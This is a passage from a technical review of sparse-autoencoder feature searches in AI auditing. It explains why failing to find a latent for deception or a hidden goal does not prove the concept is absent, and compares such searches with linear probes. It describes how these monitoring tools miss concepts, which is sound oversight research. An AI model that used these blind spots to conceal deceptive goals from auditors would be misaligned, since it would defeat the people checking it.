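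The clearest failures come from artificial data, and the experiments don't show how many concepts in a large language model have shapes that a dictionary design can miss. But the problem persisted in more realistic tests. On activations from an image model shown ten classes of picture, SpaDE had the most specific latents for every class and scored a perfect 1 on a few, while the scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied from class to class. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that switching designs can expose new concepts or hide known ones. An auditor who searches with only one design therefore tests for only some of the shapes a concept could take.

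### What stays in the reconstruction error

When a dictionary has no latent for a concept, some or all of the concept's contribution to the activation goes into the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The average size of that error is a poor guide to whether the dictionary covers rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears at one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length there. If that activation is of typical size, the concept makes up only a ten-millionth of the total variance, and a dictionary could explain 99.9999% of the variance without covering it.

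Real dictionaries fall far short of that figure. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran public SAEs on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then fitted a linear map to predict each activation's reconstruction error from the activation itself. On held-out activations, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. If a dictionary omits a set of directions altogether, the error contains the activation's component along them, which a linear map can compute. The result therefore suggests that these dictionaries leave large parts of activation space uncovered.

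Larger dictionaries mostly had high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active latents was fixed. Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part had worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents than the other, which suggests that this part contains fewer features that a bigger dictionary could learn. It still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so an auditor can't dismiss it as noise. The study doesn't show which concepts are in either part.

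Training an SAE until its loss can't fall any further doesn't solve the problem. Dorrell derives conditions for what an optimal dictionary may leave in the error. Let u be the direction of a missing concept, s its strength on each input minus its average strength, and σ² the variance of that strength. For every latent, with direction w, the negative of the cosine of the angle between w and u must lie between the smallest and largest values of

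λs / σ²

on the inputs where that latent is silent. If it lies outside this range, adjusting the latent would lower the loss, so the dictionary is not optimal.

The condition is easier to read for a concept that is either off or on with strength a, occurs with frequency p, and sometimes occurs while the latent is silent. It then becomes

−λ/(ap) ≤ cos(w, u) ≤ λ/(a(1 − p))

With λ = 1, a = 10 and p equal to one in a million, the lower limit is −100,000, which rules out nothing because a cosine is never below −1. The upper limit is 0.1, so the concept can stay in the error as long as its direction is at least 84 degrees from every latent's direction. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually closer to perpendicular than that, so a rare concept that occurs independently of everything the dictionary covers can easily meet this condition.

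A concept that occurs only with a broader one behaves differently. Dorrell's example is a dictionary with a latent for dogs but none for labradors. The labrador concept is always inactive when the dog latent is, so the permitted range for the cosine shrinks to a single value. Unless the cosine matches that value exactly, training tilts the dog latent towards the labrador direction. The auditor then finds a dog latent with a slightly altered direction and nothing that looks like a labrador concept.

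Under these conditions, an optimal dictionary may omit a concept, but it won't necessarily do so. The conditions also assume a fixed number of latents. Dorrell shows that if some activation has an error longer than λ, adding one more latent could reduce the loss. With enough latents, only errors no longer than λ would remain, but these could still contain a concept that the model represents weakly.

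### Dictionaries scored against known features

Without a full list of a real model's concepts, nobody can count how many its dictionary has missed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. To favor the SAEs, they gave each dictionary exactly 3,200 latents and the correct target number of active latents. They then looked for the latent closest in direction to each true feature. Because this method starts from the true features, it also counts those that no latent matches, which SynthSAEBench's average excludes.

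When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, one of these three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, as expected from how the loss is calculated. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than the same researchers' dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, which used 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions.

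The researchers also tested whether the usual benchmarks would reveal a poor dictionary. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but kept parts of each SAE at or near random values. In one version, the latents' directions were random and fixed. In another, the directions could move only a limited distance from a random start. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent were random.

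| Benchmark | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An auditor therefore can't cite good benchmark scores as evidence that the dictionary has a latent for a particular concept. The result doesn't show that fully trained dictionaries are random, since the unrestricted parts of each SAE could adapt to the random parts.

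### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, review mixed evidence on how serious this is. Some earlier work found that the directions in TopK dictionaries are fairly stable, while other work found that the strengths assigned to them are not.

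They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough to determine which latents activate. For some dictionaries, given any encoder that assigns the strengths, there is another that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions east, north and northeast, and can use two at a time. It can describe a point two units east and one unit north as 2 east plus 1 north, or as 1 east plus 1.41 northeast. The second description is just as accurate, but it leaves the north latent inactive.

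Training several dictionaries with different seeds protects against bad luck in training, but it doesn't help with a concept that hardly occurs in the text. If each dictionary had a 40% chance of including a latent for a concept, independently of the others, at least one of five would include it 92% of the time. However, dictionaries trained on the same text tend to miss the same concepts, because a concept that is rare for one is rare for all of them. Peng and colleagues also found that less common features were less likely to persist from one dictionary size to the next.

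### Why finding no difference does not prove there is none

The failures above are specific to particular dictionaries, and a better dictionary might avoid them. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a more general limit. Let φ(s) be the activation that a model computes for input s, and let g be any tool that reads activations, such as an SAE. If g gives different outputs for two inputs, their activations must differ, because g gives only one output for each activation, but if g gives the same output for both, their activations may still differ.

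A toy example proves the second half. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the dictionary has one latent, which depends only on the first number.

| | Activation for an honest text | Activation for a deceptive text | Latent's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 for both |
| **Model B** | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | 3 for both |

Model B distinguishes the two texts and model A does not, but the auditor sees the same readings from both. Any conclusion based only on those readings must be the same for both models, so the auditor can't use them to prove that model A lacks the distinction.

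Sparse autoencoders typically assign the same latent strengths to different activations. For example, when 160 latents are active in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the strength of each one depends on a single weighted sum of the activation's 2,304 numbers. These 160 sums can't determine all 2,304 numbers, so the activation can move in at least 2,144 independent directions without changing the strength of any active latent, as long as the movement is too small to activate another latent.

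According to Mahran, a null result proves that a concept is absent only if the tool preserves all the information in the representation it reads, and only for that representation. An auditor can meet the first requirement by keeping the reconstruction error alongside the latents, since the reconstruction and the error add up to the original activation. But activations also reflect wording, topic and position, so the readings for an honest and a deceptive text will almost always differ, whether or not the model represents deception. The auditor then has to work out which differences concern deception, and any method that discards the rest will again give some different activations the same reading.

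In practice, the theorem means that a feature search can almost never prove a concept absent. A negative result can still be useful, depending on the audit's sensitivity. The theorem doesn't establish that sensitivity, because it doesn't specify how often the states that a tool merges differ in the audited concept. Mahran also treats each distinction as either present or absent, but acknowledges that real distinctions are noisy and come in degrees.

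The theorem is more useful for choosing a second test. If a tool merges two states, running it again on those states will never separate them. Mahran shows that another tool lets the auditor distinguish more states only if it separates at least one pair that the existing tools merge. A second dictionary trained on the same text may add little, but a probe trained on examples of the concept could use directions that the dictionary omits.

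### Restricting the dictionary to one domain

An auditor who wants to know about one subject doesn't need a dictionary that covers every subject. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features it needs if its training text covers a single domain. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a disease comes up once in ten million tokens of web text but once in 20,000 tokens of medical text, switching to medical text makes a latent for it 500 times as useful for reconstructing the model's activations.

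To test this, they trained SAEs on one layer of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). They compared these with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text. On medical text, the specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance, and a linear map could predict less of their remaining error. This suggests that the specialised SAEs missed fewer directions. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and femur injuries, while the examples from the general dictionary included latents for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

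The evidence that the dictionary is complete is weaker than the evidence that it is an improvement. A disease that appears in three of the 195,000 questions barely affects the average error. The researchers also scored how well each latent's description predicts when the latent fires, but that score can't reveal a disease that has no latent. A more direct test would start from a list of medical concepts and count how many are missing from the dictionary.

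A specialised dictionary is best suited to an audit whose subject is known in advance, such as one that checks whether a developer has removed a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. The auditor can collect text about virology and train the dictionary on it. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would first have to guess what the goal is about.

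## Features that exist but do not fire or are mislabelled

An auditor can report a concept as absent even when the dictionary contains a latent for it. The latent may not fire on some real instances of the concept, or it may fire correctly but have a label that the auditor doesn't recognise. Both failures are easy to overlook because the latent looks convincing in every example where it does fire.

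### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an easily checked concept, whether a word starts with a given letter. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on most words that start with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations could identify its first letter. Another latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

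The "short" latent carried the missing information. Its component along the probe's "starts with S" direction was about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the activation. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. Once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from it, switching it off had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over the direction of a more general concept and the general latent stops firing on those inputs.

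The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is f₁ + f₂, because the word also starts with S. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Direction that triggers it | Direction it adds to the reconstruction |
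|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| "Short" | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

On "short", the general latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the specific one with strength 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂, which is exact for every δ. On other words that start with S, only the general latent fires, with strength 1, and the reconstruction is again exact. If "short" occurs with frequency p₁₁ and other S words with frequency p₁₀, the average total strength of the two latents is

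p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The average total strength falls steadily as δ rises, so a penalty on total strength pushes training towards δ = 1, where the general latent does not fire on "short". With frequencies of 5% and 20%, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25 without reducing accuracy. If every latent's direction must have length 1, the "short" latent has to fire with strength 1.41 instead of 1, but the total on that word still falls from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents has the same effect, because only one latent fires on "short" instead of two.

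Absorption is often partial because concepts vary in strength. In one of the researchers' toy experiments, the general latent fired at 1.00 when its concept occurred alone at full strength. It fired at only 0.22 when the specific concept was also present, and it did not fire at all when the general concept's strength then dropped to 0.75. An auditor who ignores weak activations would count the last two cases as misses.

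The same thing could happen with a more important concept than spelling, such as deception. If phishing emails are common in the training text, a latent for phishing could absorb the deception direction, and the general deception latent would then not fire on those emails.

### Measuring absorption

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

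1. Train a linear probe for the letter, and find the few latents that best predict it.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's ability to name the letter.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect points slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

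The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. It is probably an underestimate, because it omits cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of 26, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to a later position in the text.

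The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Sparsity also affected the kind of error. When few latents were active at once (a low L0), the best latent for a letter tended to have high precision, meaning that most of its activations were correct, but low recall (also called sensitivity). At high L0 the pattern reversed. The best balance was at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the layers and 50–100 in the second, but it varied by letter, and no dictionary matched the probe. A very sparse dictionary therefore gives an auditor relatively trustworthy detections but only weak evidence that a concept is absent.

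Specific concepts can also disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a family such as apple, banana and pear, all kinds of fruit. Suppose k members of the family are active at once, and each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by a residual of size α. Giving each its own latent costs kλ in penalties. A single fruit latent costs only λ, but leaves an error of α² for each member. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

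λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active members and about 1.1 for ten. In artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 conditions tested. An auditor looking for a specific concept in such a dictionary would find only the family it belongs to.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, later extended the absorption measure to all layers, to partial absorption and to cases where several latents jointly absorb a feature. Of the seven SAE designs compared, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, had the best absorption scores. Two 2026 papers report less absorption after changing how SAEs are trained. *C²R* attributes the problem to penalties computed on one input at a time, and adds a term that encourages a consistent choice of latents across inputs. *Improving Robustness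 In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* disrupts patterns of words occurring together during training.

Much of this evidence comes from spelling tasks, though. *Tree SAE* (2026), a design built for hierarchies of concepts, also measures absorption with the first-letter task. Spelling is convenient because every word has a known first letter, but a dictionary that shows little absorption on spelling could still absorb deception into a latent for phishing.

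### How reliably individual latents fire

The first-letter test requires a concept whose instances are all known. Tian and colleagues removed this requirement by testing each latent on new texts that resemble its own activating examples. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten such texts per latent from 15 short examples, which were the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. The model was not given a written description of the latent, so a bad label could not cause a low score.

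Some well-interpreted latents did poorly on this test, and the human judges mostly confirmed that the new texts were good matches. Of the 62 failing texts they checked, they rated only one as unrelated to the activating examples. They also recognised bad matches, since they rated all 16 texts written for a different latent as weakly related or unrelated. The failures are therefore mostly real, but a few may be artefacts, since three of the eight well-interpreted latents that never fired on the new texts may have failed because the relevant words came right at the start, with no preceding context.

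Before measuring sensitivity, the researchers excluded rare latents and those that fired on fewer than 90% of their own examples when the text was trimmed to about ten tokens on either side of the activating token. The second filter alone removed 51% of the latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. Across 112 smaller dictionaries, it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

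The published averages thus describe common latents that respond to short passages. A statement is often a lie only because it contradicts something hundreds of words earlier. A latent that depends on such context would probably not fire on a 21-token excerpt, and so would be excluded from the study. The averages may therefore be least representative of the latents that auditors care about most.

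Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. The decline appeared in all seven designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. The true decline may be steeper, because the filter removed more latents from the larger dictionaries. An auditor who switches to a larger dictionary to cover rarer concepts may therefore get latents that fire less reliably.

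### Competition for a fixed number of places

In a TopK SAE, a latent can fire on an input only if it ranks among the top k. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that when all k places are filled, any new latent that becomes active must displace another. They gave models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives. Some latents that had been active on the noun stopped firing, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. This also happened in SAEs without a fixed limit on active latents, so competition for places can't be the whole explanation. The comparison covers all the latents active on the noun, so the lost ones may not be those that represent shovels.

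In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the budget directly. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three budgets, then checked whether latents active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. The figures below are for rare latents.

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active budget** (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
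| **Dictionary size** (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

A larger budget makes latents less reliable, even though it gives each of them more chances to fire, because the extra places go to latents with low scores that are close together. With a budget of 128, the last latent admitted and the first one excluded had almost equal scores in 54% of cases, compared with 10% for a budget of 32. A small change in wording can then reverse their order. One latent ranked 128th on the original sentence but 155th on a paraphrase with the same content, so it did not fire on the paraphrase. An auditor could still have seen it by inspecting the scores before the cutoff was applied, instead of only the list of active latents.

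These results don't fully agree with the earlier ones. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose with the number of active latents. They averaged over all the latents that passed their filters and tested much larger dictionaries, while Huang and colleagues looked at rare latents separately. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over each text before running the SAE, which auditors don't normally do. Neither study supports a general rule for choosing a dictionary, so it is safer to measure the sensitivity of the particular latents an audit relies on.

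Huang and colleagues also propose a repair. During training, they add a penalty when a latent that was active on the original text does not score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the latents just below the cutoff. On texts not used to design the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents (those active on 0.5–5% of inputs) in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points in a Qwen model, and sensitivity fell slightly in a Gemma model. The averages exclude less frequent latents, so a hidden goal that becomes active once in a million tokens is far outside the range tested.

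### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A latent that fires on every instance of a concept doesn't help an auditor who can't find it. When there are tens of thousands of latents or more, auditors often search the labels instead of reading examples. A language model usually writes each label from a sample of texts that activate the latent, and a score measures how well a model can use the label to predict which other texts activate it.

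A latent's label can be too narrow because the texts that activate it most strongly are often nearly alike. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that this similarity steers the labelling model towards a literal pattern the texts happen to share, and added randomly chosen activating texts to counter it. For example, a latent for broken promises might fire most strongly on court reports about divorce. If it is labelled "divorce proceedings", an auditor searching for deception will miss it.

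A label can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that the public database Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The latent responded to the programming language Dart, and texts written from a more specific label activated it strongly. An auditor who searched the labels for Dart would have missed the latent, and one who tested it on general web development would have concluded that it was dead or unreliable.

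*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assessed the labels of all 16,384 latents in one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Three experts each made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, and a classifier extended these to the rest. Depending on the expert, 45–51% of the latents had labels that matched their behaviour, and another 43–46% showed no coherent pattern. The remaining latents, roughly 5–9%, were nearly all labelling errors, in which the label omitted a pattern such as a shared word fragment or topic.

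These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the judgements with a reference set that one of the researchers labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' judgements scored 0.60–0.65, but the classifier's extensions scored only 0.23–0.29. A rule that relied on automatic scores alone did worse in one important respect, labelling 58% of the latents with no coherent pattern as "well explained".

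The experts also found a problem that checking individual labels could not reveal. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fired on "state". Both labels were accurate, but the first latent did not fire on "state", which an expert noticed only by reading the two latents' examples side by side.

An auditor who has some known instances of the concept can search for latents without relying on their labels. The auditor runs the model on these instances and on similar texts without the concept, then ranks the latents by how differently they fire on the two groups. Karvonen and colleagues use this method to select latents for one of their benchmarks. The method would find the broken-promises latent whatever its label, but only if the instances include the kinds of deception that activate it.

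### Combining several latents

Feature splitting occurs when a concept is spread over several latents, none of which covers it alone. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with no general latent left. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with capital "L". Unlike absorption, such a split follows a sensible boundary and does little harm if the auditor finds all the parts.

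One remedy is to count the concept as present whenever any of the relevant latents fires. Suppose 400 of 10,000 words start with the letter L. The lowercase latent fires on 270 of them and on 20 other words. The capital latent adds 80 correct words and 30 errors. Ten latents for particular words, such as "London" and "like", have absorbed the concept for some words. They add 40 correct words but 100 errors, because they sometimes fire on related words like "Paris". The latents mostly fire in place of one another, so we can assume that no two fire on the same word.

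| Latents used | Correct | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase only | 270 | 20 | 67.5% | 93% |
| Lowercase or capital | 350 | 50 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| All twelve | 390 | 150 | 97.5% | 72% |

The combined group gives much better evidence of absence than the lowercase latent alone. If the lowercase latent does not fire on a word, the odds that the word starts with L fall to about a third of their previous value. If none of the group's twelve latents fires, the odds fall to about a fortieth.

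False alarms become a serious problem when the concept is rare. If only four of the 10,000 words started with L and the error rates stayed the same, the twelve latents would flag nearly all four, along with about 156 other words. An auditor who combines many latents therefore needs to check the hits and correct for the number of latents examined.

Chanin and colleagues detect a split by adding latents one at a time, as long as each one raises F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by more than 0.03. In the example, the capital latent raises F1 from 0.78 to 0.88, but adding the ten word latents together lowers it to 0.83. Stopping at the best F1 would therefore leave out the latents that had absorbed the concept. That may suit someone building a classifier, but an auditor who mainly wants to avoid misses should keep them.

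### The dispute over benchmarks

Choosing a dictionary with good SAEBench scores may not avoid these problems, because researchers disagree about how much those scores mean. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six SAEBench evaluations by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking their scores during training, and comparing some of the scores with the true features in artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*.

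Two of the evaluations failed badly. Both switch off the latents most associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether this removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether it damages only the classifier for the chosen concept. At its standard setting, SCR scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP scores at the same setting barely correlated with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both gave SAEs lower scores as training progressed.

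The most reliable evaluation was a version of sparse probing, which predicts labelled concepts from a few latents, run on 113 datasets. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% between repeated runs, but it still distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. In the artificial data, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy on simple probing tasks, although the average match between the SAEs' latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

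Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) take a more favourable view in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, which studies SAEs applied to pruned models, from which developers have removed some weights to save computation. This matters for audits because latents in an SAE trained on the original model can stop firing on the pruned one. Gupte and colleagues argue that four groups of SAEBench metrics are together enough to detect this damage. Reconstruction scores show whether the SAE still fits the activations, absorption shows whether individual latents still fire, and SCR and TPP show whether edits to latents still have their intended effects. They warn against relying on reconstruction alone, because a score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of latents behave incorrectly.

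Their argument shows that the four groups target different failures, but not that each one detects its target. Chanin's results are direct evidence that SCR and TPP often don't, so the claim that the four groups are sufficient is hard to accept. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, which may be more reliable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a further weakness in reconstruction scores: in some models, a single dominant component accounts for so much of the activation that reconstructing it well can hide large errors in everything else.

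Even a reliable benchmark would report an average over many latents or concepts, so a dictionary with an average sensitivity of 0.9 can contain a deception latent that fires on only one lie in five.

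## Checking a negative finding with trained probes and activation verbalisers

An auditor who doubts a dictionary can examine the same activations with a linear probe, which is trained on labelled examples to detect a named concept, or with an activation verbaliser, a language model that describes an activation in words.

A probe doesn't use the dictionary, so it avoids the last three of the five steps at which a feature search can fail. It still fails if the inputs don't activate the concept or the layer doesn't carry it, so the probe and the search can both miss the same concept.

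Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, and a probe succeeds 90% of the time when the first two steps succeed. The feature search alone misses the concept 41% of the time. If the two tools fail independently after those two steps, adding the probe cuts this to 21%. An auditor who treated the two results as fully independent would underestimate the miss rate at 11%. No tool using the same inputs and layer can bring the rate below 19%, because at least one of the first two steps fails that often.

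### Training a linear probe

The auditor collects texts that contain the concept and similar texts that do not, runs the model on them, and records the activation x at a chosen layer and token position. The probe computes a score, w·x + b, and converts it into a probability that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to minimise the log loss, which is −log p for a text with the concept and −log(1 − p) for a text without it. The auditor then tests the probe on new texts. If the probe does no better than a constant prediction, such as 50% for every text when half contain the concept, it has detected no sign of the concept.

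A simpler method skips this optimisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers found a direction for refusal. They averaged a model's activations on prompts it refuses, subtracted the average on matched prompts it should answer, and measured how far new activations extend along the resulting direction.

A probe can fail because the activations contain no information about the concept, but there are at least three other explanations. The information may be there in a form that no weighted sum can read. The auditor may have used too few examples, or the probe may have read the wrong layer or token position.

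A small sample can make a probe appear to find a concept that is absent or miss one that is present. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of up to 2,305 training examples perfectly, even random labels. Only new texts can show whether the probe learned anything, and a small test set isn't decisive. On 20 balanced test texts, a probe whose true accuracy is 70% will get 12 or fewer right about 23% of the time, while guessing will get 12 or more right about 25% of the time. If accuracy is still rising as the auditor adds training examples, the probe may be failing because it has too few examples rather than because the model lacks the concept.

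Token position matters because a model may gather information about a whole prompt at one token. Barez and colleagues describe searching over layers and token positions as a standard first step, but warn that models can represent the same information in many places. Such a search also produces some high scores by chance. If an auditor tries 200 combinations of layer and position on the same 20 test texts, about four will reach 75% accuracy even if none contains information about the concept. The auditor should choose the best combination on one set of texts and report its accuracy on another.

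### DeepMind's comparison on harmful intent

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared probes with SAE latents at detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. A request counted as harmful even if it came with a successful jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. Another 3,850 prompts tested the probes out of distribution, using different datasets and jailbreaks not seen in training. Some prompts were harmful but looked innocent, while others only looked harmful, such as those that asked only how many words a harmful request contained. All the tools used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

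A dense probe, which uses every number in the activation, was almost perfect on both familiar and new prompts. The best single SAE latent did worse on both. The original SAEs were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, and training them further on the model's own chat responses narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The team also trained probes on between 2 and 50 latents. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on new ones. The researchers had expected the reverse because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less able to exploit accidental patterns in the training data.

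Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation generally did only slightly worse than probes trained on the activation itself. The SAE had therefore lost some of the relevant information, but seems to have spread most of it over several latents. An auditor who looked for a single "harmful intent" latent would have found a partial one at best, even though the activations contained nearly everything needed to recognise harmful requests.

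One possible explanation from the DeepMind team is that the SAE failed to learn a concept that the model represents. Another is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and the dense probe combines many related ones. If so, the model has no harmful-intent feature, but harmful intent can still be decoded from it. An auditor who reports that a model lacks such a feature should therefore state that the concept may still be decodable.

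A probe can also score well by detecting something other than the intended concept. In an early version of the experiment, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers found this difference by inspecting the latents and removed it before making the comparison. The SAE therefore contributed to the dense probe's success on new prompts, although the researchers think simpler methods could probably have found the same flaw.

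Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating the result as a test of whether SAEs decompose activations completely. In his view, a probe restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than a dense one even if the dictionary were perfect. This is a fair objection to concluding that SAEs are incomplete, but it matters less for an audit. Whatever caused the gap, an auditor who relied on latents alone would have underestimated what the activations reveal.

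### Known and unknown concepts

The same pattern holds across many other concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, review a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents had no advantage over those trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, even with scarce data or wrong labels. The DeepMind team interprets the same study slightly more favourably, as showing that SAEs occasionally did better when many labels were wrong or, possibly, when data were limited. In a second comparison, on 500 concepts, four simpler methods outperformed the SAE, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept.

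Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all come from tasks in which someone names the concept beforehand. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction can't contain more information about the concept than the activation does. A probe trained directly on the activation avoids this limit, but it can only test for concepts that someone has already thought of. SAEs have done better at finding out which concepts matter, such as what makes readers click on a headline.

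This division suits audits that look for a named concept. An auditor who can define the concept and collect examples of it should not report it absent on the basis of a feature search alone. If the audit is looking for an unknown goal, the auditor has nothing to label. The SAE may still provide leads, but failing to find a suspicious latent is weak evidence that no goal exists.

Auditors can name some concepts that they can't isolate in data. Marks gives the example of a model that might tell people what it thinks is correct, or what it expects them to think is correct. Both produce the same answer in most of the available data. A probe trained on that data may detect either one, so neither its success nor its failure shows which the model is doing. Marks thinks much of interpretability's value lies in such cases. A critic in the same discussion doubted that the problem would arise often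 if researchers put enough effort into creating the data.

### When every linear probe must fail

If the average activation of inputs that contain the concept equals the average activation of inputs that do not, no linear probe can have a lower log loss than the best constant prediction. Some linear probe can whenever these two averages, called class means, differ. This mathematical result underlies LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues (2023) that edits activations so that linear classifiers can no longer detect a concept.

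To prove this, let μ₁ be the mean activation with the concept and μ₀ the mean without it. A probe's average score is w·μ₁ + b for the first group and w·μ₀ + b for the second. Log loss is a convex function of the score (its graph curves upwards), so the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. If μ₁ = μ₀, both groups have the same average score, and giving every input that score would result in a log loss no higher than the probe's.

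For the other direction, let s be the share of inputs that contain the concept, and start from the best constant prediction, with w = 0 and p = s. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w is then

−s(1 − s)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the means differ, this is not zero, and moving w slightly towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

A case with two-dimensional activations shows how little the result rules out. Suppose the activation takes one of four values, all equally common.

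| Activation | Concept |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Present |
| (−1, −1) | Present |
| (1, −1) | Absent |
| (−1, 1) | Absent |

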